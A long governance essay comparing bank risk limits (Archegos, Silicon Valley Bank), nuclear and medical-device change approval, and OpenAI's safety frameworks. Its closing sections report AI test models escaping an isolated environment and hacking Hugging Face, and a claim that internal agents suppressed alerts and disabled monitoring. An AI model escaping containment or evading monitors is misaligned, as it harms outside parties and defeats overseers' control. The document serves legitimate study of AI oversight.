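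Archegos was on the agenda of the committee's first meeting, in September 2020. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and bring the client back to a future meeting, but set no date. It next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021. By then the client's positions in the swaps business had reached $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next largest client. The lawyers found no evidence that any executive on the committee passed this information upwards. The head of the investment bank and the bank's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about the problem on the evening of 24 March, two days before the default.

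There may have been another way for the figures to reach senior management. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, notes that US rules for swap dealers require the board or chief executive of the unit to review quarterly reports on risk exposure. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of both British subsidiaries and sat on the committee that was supposed to pass important risk information upwards. It is not known whether he read the reports.

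The bank's attempts to reduce the risk were timid. In February 2021 its software engineers calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The head of the traders' risk team apparently never shared that figure with the credit risk department, and asked for gentler rules, which would require about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March the committee decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if there was no progress within about a week. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos with both risk teams' approval, and on 12 March it renewed $13 billion of positions for two years, mostly at the old 7.5% margin.

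Afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the bank removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. It also imposed strict time limits for ending breaches. One recommendation from the inquiry was to "treat limits as limits".

A drafting rule can give that phrase some content by stating what happens when a measure goes over the line:

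> From the day of a breach, the unit may not add to the position. The chief risk officer sets a date, within ten working days, for returning inside the limit. If that date passes, or if the measured value reaches twice the limit, the chair of the board's risk committee must receive the figures within one day. Until the breach ends, only that committee may raise the limit, make the scenario less severe or move the position to a unit with more room under its own limit.

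The numbers are illustrative, but they can easily be tested against the table. Archegos's scenario exposure was 240% of its limit on 16 July 2020, so under the rule the chair would have had the figures by the next day, more than eight months before the default. The rule would have applied in April based on potential exposure. The directors might still have done nothing, though they had just demanded an inquiry into a smaller loss of the same type.

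Ten working days is short for a client whose positions take weeks to sell, and a forced sale can cause the loss that the limit was meant to prevent. The rule therefore stops new positions immediately but lets the chief risk officer ask the committee for more time to unwind the old ones. Under the rule, the bank would also have faced many alarms from the potential exposure measure, since staff doubted it for every client. The alarms would have been a nuisance, but they would have given somebody a strong reason to repair the measure, which was easier to ignore at Credit Suisse.

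### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 to 2023: a changed assumption

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which exposed it to rising interest rates.

The limit concerned the economic value of equity, which is what the bank's assets are worth today minus what its obligations are worth today. A bank usually limits how far this value may fall if interest rates jump. To calculate it, somebody has to assume how long depositors will stay, because a deposit that stays for years at a low interest rate is valuable to the bank when rates rise and offsets the loss on its bonds.

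A simplified example shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and its limit on losses from a one-point rise in rates is 15% of equity. Such a rise cuts the value of the bonds by 4%, or $4 billion. If staff assume that the deposits behave like two-year debt, the bank gains about 2% on them, or $1.8 billion. The net loss is $2.2 billion, or 22% of equity, which breaches the limit. If staff assume three years, the gain is $2.7 billion and the net loss is $1.3 billion, or 13% of equity, which is within the limit even though the bank's bonds and deposits are the same.

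The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and criticised its own supervisors as well. The bank had exceeded its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. *Additional Topics*, part of that review, mentions an internal supervisory report from the last quarter of 2021 that noted a breach of the bank's limit on the economic value of equity. In April 2022, as rates were beginning to climb, the bank lowered its measured risk by assuming a longer life for its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The reviewers considered the change poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little history on them, and depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise.

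The bank's managers knew about the breaches, and so did some of its supervisors. In June 2022 a Federal Reserve report on unrealised bond losses listed Silicon Valley Bank among the banks with the largest losses relative to core capital, and no larger bank ranked above it. According to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*, the reviewers concluded that supervisors had underestimated the weaknesses in governance, liquidity and interest-rate risk, so the bank kept good ratings.

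The chief risk officer, who should have questioned the new assumption, gave up the role in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent successor for about eight months. Management's updates to the directors did not properly draw attention to the bank's liquidity problems (its difficulty in finding cash for withdrawals) until November. By then the bank had removed some of its protection against rising interest rates, because it was more worried that falling rates would reduce its profits.

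Deposits had already fallen from about $198 billion at the end of March 2022 to $173 billion at the end of December. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

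The rule on changing methods would have caught some of this, but the formula at Silicon Valley Bank could stay the same while one input changed. A bank's models have hundreds of inputs, and directors cannot vote on all of them. They can vote on the few that matter most:

> The board approves every assumption that could, if changed alone, move a reported value from outside a limit to inside it. A proposal to change one must show the result under the old assumption and name an observation that would prove the new one wrong. These assumptions do not change while the chief risk officer post is vacant.

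In the simplified bank, the life of the deposits belongs on the list, since adding one year to it ends the breach. Directors shown a consultant's study might well have approved the change anyway, so the proposal should name in advance an observation that would reopen the question. If the bank had named two consecutive quarters of falling deposits, the directors would have had to return to the question well before the following March.

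For an AI developer, the same rule would apply to an assumption such as how much effort an attacker will spend getting around a model's refusals. The safeguards may pass if staff assume ten hours and fail if they assume a hundred. The choice of ten would then be as important as the limit itself, and directors could approve the limit without knowing what staff had assumed.

### Bad management or bad limits

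The inquiries offer good evidence for blaming the managers. The Federal Reserve called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and faulted its directors for not holding senior leaders to account. JPMorgan's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) judged the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" to have been poor. The lawyers in the Credit Suisse inquiry were the most explicit, writing that the bank did not lack an architecture of controls and that its systems had identified the risks. Credit Suisse's *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021) accepted the findings. On this view, better drafting would have made no difference, because managers who ignored the existing limits would also have ignored better ones.

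The view fits some of the conduct at Credit Suisse, where a risk appetite statement would not have given executives the will to have a difficult conversation with a valued client. Bloomberg also reports that the bank lost far more on Archegos than its Wall Street counterparts did. Even if the client deceived all of them, something about Credit Suisse made a difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was the people, the margin terms or the limits.

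The objection assumes that managers broke the rules, but many of the important steps had approval. JPMorgan's model reviewers passed the new model, and its chief executive agreed to the higher limit. At Credit Suisse, the risk department accepted the milder scenario, and the proper officers signed the exceptions. Silicon Valley Bank had a study to justify its new assumption. The procedures let managers under pressure end a breach on paper, or excuse it, without going to the board. A board can correct that defect in the written rules without first finding better managers.

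The three rules mostly change who decides, and they do not guarantee that the new decision-makers will be stricter. Credit Suisse's directors had pressed for action after the Malachite loss, so there is reason to think they would have wanted to hear about a breach several times larger. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, the reviewers found that directors who did learn of the risks put short-term profit ahead of managing them, so another breach report might have achieved very little.

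The cases also give qualified support to Newell's complaint that examiners put process first. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a figure for the unrealised losses on its bonds, which did not depend on assumptions about how long depositors would stay. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends guidance for supervisors on assessing both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk* reports that the inspector general also blamed management for not introducing adequate controls as the balance sheet grew. A board could protect itself by asking for at least one raw figure next to each modelled one. For JPMorgan's portfolio, the face value of the positions would have worked, since it tripled while the modelled risk fell by half.

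Three failures cannot show how often limits work, because banks that sell down a position after a breach, or tolerate the breach and get lucky, do not end up in Senate reports. Each of these banks also had at least one measure that gave a usable warning months before the loss, and the problem was how people responded to it. The drafting rules help a board in that position. They would help much less if a company's tests had missed the danger altogether, which is a more realistic worry for an AI developer than for a bank with decades of price data.

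## Changes approved in advance at nuclear plants and for medical devices

Two US regulators let companies change sensitive equipment without asking permission each time, as long as the change meets conditions that the regulator has already approved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for nuclear plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for medical devices, including software that uses AI. Unlike a bank limit, which caps how much of a familiar risk a firm carries, these schemes determine whether a new version is close enough to the old one for the old approval to cover it. An AI developer's board would face that question at almost every release.

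### Eight tests for a change at a nuclear plant

The operator of a US nuclear plant keeps an up-to-date safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and their calculated consequences. Plants run for decades, so engineers regularly want to replace a pump or rewrite a procedure. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets them do this without the NRC's prior approval if the change passes eight tests and doesn't alter the technical specifications, which are the operating conditions in the plant's licence.

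The current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. An operator needs a licence amendment before any change that would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the report, or in its consequences;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences if it does;
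- make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
- make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
- depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies.

The regulation does not define a minimal increase, but NRC staff gave a figure for consequences, which usually means the radiation dose that people would receive. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose stays within a guideline value for that type of accident. The guideline value can be much stricter than the limit.

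Suppose workers at a nuclear plant could drop a fuel assembly and release radioactive gas. The calculated dose at the edge of the site is 3 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the limit is 25 rem and the guideline value is 6.3 rem. The operator wants to fit new ventilation filters that catch slightly less of the gas, which would raise the calculated dose to 4 rem. The change passes this test because the increase of 1 rem is less than 2.2 rem, which is 10% of the gap between the current dose and the limit, and the new dose is below the guideline value. If the new filters are also no more likely to fail and create no new kind of accident, the operator can install them without asking the NRC.

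If a cheaper filter would raise the dose to 5.5 rem, the increase of 2.5 rem would be too large for the operator to make the change without NRC approval. An engineer might then find a newer computer program that puts the dose at only 4.5 rem. The operator still could not go ahead alone, because switching to another method counts as a departure unless the NRC has approved that method for the same purpose. In 2012, JPMorgan's traders stayed within their limit because the bank made a similar switch in how it calculated risk.

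The rule is more flexible about adjustments within an existing method, allowing an operator to change one element of a calculation if the results are essentially the same or more cautious. Staff at a bank or AI developer could likewise adopt a stricter test immediately and need approval only for a more lenient one.

Small changes can still add up, because each new change is measured from the plant's current state, which includes earlier changes made under the rule. From 4 rem, the next change could add up to 2.1 rem, bringing the dose to 6.1 rem. The guideline value would then leave room for only 0.2 rem more. Without that fixed ceiling, the operator could keep using up a tenth of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit with each change. An AI developer that compares each model only with its predecessor has the same problem, and needs a ceiling that does not move with each release.

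An advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified, though the staff and the industry both accepted it. The objection seems fair, since nothing about radiation makes 10% the right share. But a fixed number lets two engineers do the same calculation and get the same answer, and the ceiling limits the damage if the number is too generous.

The operator must record in writing why each change did not need approval. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the reasoning. The instructions for inspectors in NRC (2001) repeat these requirements. Another NRC guide for inspectors covers the screening stage, when staff decide whether a change needs a full review, so inspectors can also look into changes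 that never got one. The NRC hears of most changes only after operators have made them, so it relies on these records to find mistakes.

The wording of the rule took decades to settle. The NRC's predecessor issued it in 1962, and Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, was still asking to consult on points where industry practice differed from NRC staff's expectations. In 1998 the Commission told its staff to rewrite the rule so that operators could make changes with minimal increases in risk, according to a later NRC guide. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, then wrote a detailed guideline, which the NRC accepted in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). Safety frameworks for AI are much younger, so a board that writes similar criteria should expect its managers to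 disagree about what they mean, and should name someone outside the release team to decide.

### Change plans for medical devices

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward when the company could improve the device's software every few months with new data. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without another submission.

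The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition. The FDA's separate guidance for all devices was still a draft in May 2026. Companies must follow the law behind the guidance, but not the guidance itself.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the company intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce them, including the results that a new version must achieve. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks. As the FDA explained in the 2024 edition, it can also require the company to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

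A plan cannot change a device's intended use, though an FDA official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that some companies try to do so. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists other changes that are generally unsuitable, including new patient populations, changes to how the device operates, and fixes for safety problems or recalls. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

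### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell apart from similar ones. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists use the result alongside other tests. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024.

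The FDA cleared a change plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025, 130 days after the application arrived (FDA, 2025). Anthropic made seven releases in the 130 days from 9 June 2026, so a review of that length for every update would be unworkable for an AI developer. The plan lets Imvaria, Fibresolve's developer, change the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add other inputs as long as it keeps the scans. It does not let Imvaria change what doctors use the software for.

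*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, it falls back on the first version. The paper dates the plan to the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's records date it to the November 2025 clearance.

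The criteria covered both sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. Imvaria tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Minimum | Largest fall allowed | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 10 points | 41.0% | 44.6% |
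| Specificity | Above 80% | 10 points | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The second version flagged 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and did not flag 191 of the 217 without it, in each case three more than the first version. These differences are too small to show that the second version is better, but the company only had to show that it was not much worse, and it did so comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1.

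A 10-point fall would have been a lot to allow, since it could have reduced sensitivity from 41% to 31%. If each version were judged only against the one before, several updates could make the software gradually worse, just as repeated filter changes could raise the dose at the nuclear plant. The minimum scores prevent that.

The weak point of advance approval is how the criteria are chosen. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers objected to the goals set in the original study. The study compared the device's specificity with a fixed 80%, but compared its sensitivity with that of an expert panel whose strict criteria identified few cases. The reviewers called this combination "not statistically sound" because both comparisons favoured the device. They still found "a small probable benefit", but required a further study on modern scans because the original ones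 dated from 2005 to 2018.

The second version was tested on the same old scans. Among the 137 thin-slice scans, the kind for which the FDA authorised the device, its specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval went down to 76%, below the 80% minimum. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria's chief executive, Joshua Reicher, acknowledge that because the test reused the same patients, it compares the two versions but cannot replace an independent study. A developer that reuses a test set also learns which kinds of change score well on it, even if it never trains on the cases. An AI company's board should therefore ask for some tests that the release team has not seen, and for criteria that have been reviewed recently.

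Few devices have such plans yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), more than half of them for radiology. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, and companies generally leave them unchanged afterwards.

There is less evidence on whether updated devices work well. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported the patients' sex, race or ethnicity, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the test patients resembled those who will use the device. *AEGIS* also points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual losses of accuracy, because nobody has to report them. Fibresolve's update illustrates the procedure, but one company's test cannot show how well plans work in general.

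### What a board can copy from a regulator

A board could adopt much of the procedure. Managers could release an update on their own only if it passed every test, and one failure would send it to the directors. Staff would write down their reasons before the release, so that an auditor could check them afterwards. The board could also borrow two of the nuclear tests almost word for word:

> An update goes to the board's risk committee if it makes possible a type of harm that the last approved assessment did not cover, or if staff propose to assess it by a less cautious method.

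Some useful parts of the schemes depend on the regulator. The NRC and the FDA employ specialists who can challenge a company's calculations, and they see the work of many companies. A board sees one company and, like a bank's board, relies on executives to propose their own rules. A board could hire a technical adviser to help it challenge those proposals, but it would still lack a regulator's legal power. A device maker breaks federal law if it departs from its plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and does not make a new submission. An executive who departs from a board's criteria may lose a job or a bonus, if the directors find out and choose to act.

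Regulators also start from an approved description of the existing product. A plant has its safety analysis report, and Fibresolve has the version that the FDA authorised. An AI developer's closest equivalent is the system card, but safeguards, access and features can all change after it is published. A board could ask whether an update differs too much from the last approved version only if staff kept a current record of that version.

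### Which AI updates fit

Both schemes rely on the intended use staying the same and on the company knowing what the change will be before making it. A nuclear plant still makes electricity after it gets new filters, and Imvaria could name the new inputs in its plan before building them into the software. Some updates to a general-purpose AI model meet both conditions, and others meet only one.

| Update | Does the use stay the same? | Does the developer know the change beforehand? |
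|---|---|---|
| The same model on faster servers | Yes | Yes |
| A filter adjusted to block fewer honest requests | Yes | Yes |
| A small model meant to be weaker than one already on sale | Mostly | In part |
| An existing model that gains control of the user's screen | No | Yes |
| An existing model opened to a new group of customers | No | Yes |
| A new model meant to be the most capable so far | No | No |

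Moving a model to faster servers is the easiest case. The board could let managers do it whenever the model's results on an agreed set of tests stay the same, within a small allowance for chance.

Filters could follow the Fibresolve pattern because they also make two kinds of error, blocking honest requests and letting dangerous ones through. Suppose the approved filter stops 980 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. The board could let managers replace it with any version that stops at least 970 and blocks fewer honest requests, and set a permanent minimum of 960 so that losses could not build up over successive replacements. Unlike lung disease, people who want to get round a filter adapt to it, so the developer would have to regularly replace some of the 1,000 requests with new attacks. It would also have to run the old filter on the new attacks, so that a harder test was not mistaken for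 a worse filter.

A small model is harder to approve in advance, because its developer knows how it plans to train the model but has to test the result to learn what it can do. A board could still do so on condition that, in each dangerous area, the model scores no higher than one already on sale, and that its safeguards are at least as strong. OpenAI's reuse of existing safeguards for later deployments depends on a similar comparison.

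New features and new customers don't qualify for advance approval because the use changes, even if the model doesn't. The FDA treats a new patient population the same way. A board could approve a list of customer types in advance, such as hospitals or vetted security firms, but each addition to the list would be a new decision about risk.

The FDA has run into the same difficulty with medical products built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says sets no policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers such products harder to confine to one intended use because they accept open-ended questions. The manufacturer may also change the underlying model, its instructions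 or its safeguards. The model often belongs to another firm, which may update it after the device goes on sale.

For such products the FDA is considering an approach closer to the way doctors qualify. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks it impractical to test every input a product might receive. Instead, a product would pass a broad set of knowledge and safety tests and then be shown to work in realistic conditions. One option is a shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care and nobody acts on its output.

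A board could apply the same idea to a new frontier model, the kind of release it knows least about in advance. Before training begins, it could choose the tests, decide who will run them and set a period of restricted access before general sale. The directors would still have to review the results, because the release would not be a modest change to an approved product.

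## OpenAI: thresholds set in advance, releases judged one by one

OpenAI sets some of its release criteria before it has a model to release. It describes dangerous levels of ability and chooses the test scores that count as a warning. Executives then judge each model on all the evidence. The board oversees those decisions but does not have to approve the criteria. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its highest level for the first time, so outsiders can now compare the written rules with what the company did.

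### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

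| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal |
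| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, completes every step of making a biological threat without human help |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

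Most of these descriptions rely on the judgment of whoever applies them. Two evaluators could disagree about which targets are reasonably hardened, or how many systems count as "many". The Critical threshold for self-improvement is the closest to a measurement, because staff can compare how long a generation of models takes to develop with how long it took in 2024. But that indicator only works once the speed-up has lasted for months.

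OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and it must protect any High model's weights during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. If a model is Critical, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

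OpenAI had not written that standard as of April 2025. It had no Critical model then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### From a score to a recommendation

Before release, staff put every covered model through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

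The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Suppose OpenAI had set the indicative score on some hacking problems at 50% (an invented figure, since the framework does not publish the real ones). If a model solves 35%, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If a model solves 60%, the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

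OpenAI's pre-set scores work like the amber lines at the card banks. OpenAI has no equivalent of the banks' red lines, because its threshold is a description and people decide whether a model fits it.

For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and an estimate of the residual risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stricter conditions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied OpenAI's 2025 text, describes the group's question as whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. A bank's board would call that figure, or some substitute for it, the risk appetite.

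The group also considers what other developers have already released. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantive, but they don't include a board vote. The board would probably want to decide for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards.

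### Who may overrule whom

Appendix B of the framework gives the chief executive, or a person they designate, all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or the designated person appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

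The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from the executives. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary.

This formally gives the directors the last word, but they can use it only if they learn of a decision in time. The appendix does not require the chief executive to inform the committee before a release or to report overruling the advisory group. The advisory group lacks the protections that the OCC's guidelines give a bank's risk executive. Under those guidelines, serious disputes between the risk executive and the chief executive must reach the directors, and the bank cannot remove the risk executive without the directors' approval. Any employee can report a suspected violation through the company's policy for raising concerns, which helps, but the board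 then depends on somebody being willing to complain.

Changes to the framework follow the same route. The advisory group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The board could reverse that decision, but it does not have to vote on the thresholds, so its role is closer to noting them than approving them.

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, appeared in December 2023 and tied decisions more closely to a rating. It limited both release and further development based on a model's risk level, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. The levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and staff repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In 2025 OpenAI removed the two lower levels, which had played no part in its work. It also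 called the repeat testing "flawed" and began assessing each safeguard separately.

That change is reasonable. A model that refuses every question in a test may still answer someone who spends a week trying to get past its refusals, so a reassuring second score could mislead its readers. But a board can compare a second score with a ceiling. The 2025 method probably yields better evidence about safeguards, but it gives directors less that they can check without relying on the advisory group's opinion.

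### Releases that need no new review

The framework's rule on scope comes closest to standing approval. The procedure applies to a new or updated deployment only if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks are "not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". If an earlier report already covers the risks, managers can go ahead with the deployment under that report.

OpenAI's procedure covers, for example, every frontier model the company plans to release, a significant new feature that means the old reports no longer apply, and a smaller or updated model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. A model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. If it is unclear whether the procedure covers a release, the advisory group decides.

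This resembles the rule for changes at nuclear plants, except that a plant's operator must also record why each change passed and report it to the regulator. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's decisions, but not releases that never reach the group, and a product team that sees no ambiguity has no reason to consult it. A board could close most of this gap by requiring a short written reason for each exempt release and a quarterly list of those releases.

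The rule also works less well for models at the top of the scale. Once a Safeguards Report covers Critical cyber risks, a stronger successor has no higher cyber threshold to cross. It would need review only because of the separate statement that every frontier model counts as a covered deployment.

Staff can also reuse earlier work when a model is not exempt. OpenAI expects in its framework that most deployments will need few new safeguards, because staff can carry over ones they have already tested. OpenAI's *Safety* lists an October 2026 post with the safety findings on GPT-6.1 Terra, published as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum of this kind means that staff assessed the new model but started from what they had already established about another one.

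### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second document on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts from a much lower level of harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered, and sorts abilities into three tiers. For cybersecurity, Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no worked-out tiers for manipulation, which it prefers to handle by monitoring after release.

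Two provisions are close to what bank directors would expect. Staff must write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A similar note on how long depositors were expected to stay would have been useful to Silicon Valley Bank's directors.

The other provision is a safety margin. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to treat a model as safe. OpenAI describes the practice as an example of its past caution and does not commit to following it every time, but a board could make it a rule with one sentence.

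Several executives and the advisory group may propose changes to this framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. The directors can object, but the text does not require them to vote on an update before it takes effect.

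### An attack during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its Frontier Governance Framework, then less than two months old, listed isolated execution with restricted network access among the company's security measures.

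The attack exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which places most of its checks before a release. For models with High cyber ability, its safeguards against misbehavior apply before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run is not obviously a deployment at all. The rules on security during development did apply to High models, but OpenAI wrote them mainly to protect the weights and its own systems. They included much less on protecting other companies from a model still in testing.

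California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem and said it has since strengthened its safeguards. Whatever the outcome, directors who approve a public statement of limits should expect lawyers to compare it with the company's conduct.

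### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was still in development when the company dealt with the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that Astra may have Critical cyber ability and pauses Astra work until it meets stricter security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework and describes its pauses in training |
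| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers |

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in August. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour. It also stopped work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. The strictest controls applied to Astra. Some Astra training and testing met them and continued, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on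 hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI also set conditions for restarting. Workloads needed stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. A monitoring system had to check tool use in the training and testing of models at least as capable as Sol, which is less powerful than Astra, and then all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

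The second 30-minute rule looks more like a bank limit than anything in the Preparedness Framework does, because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default action when people are unsure. Its weakness is the monitor. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

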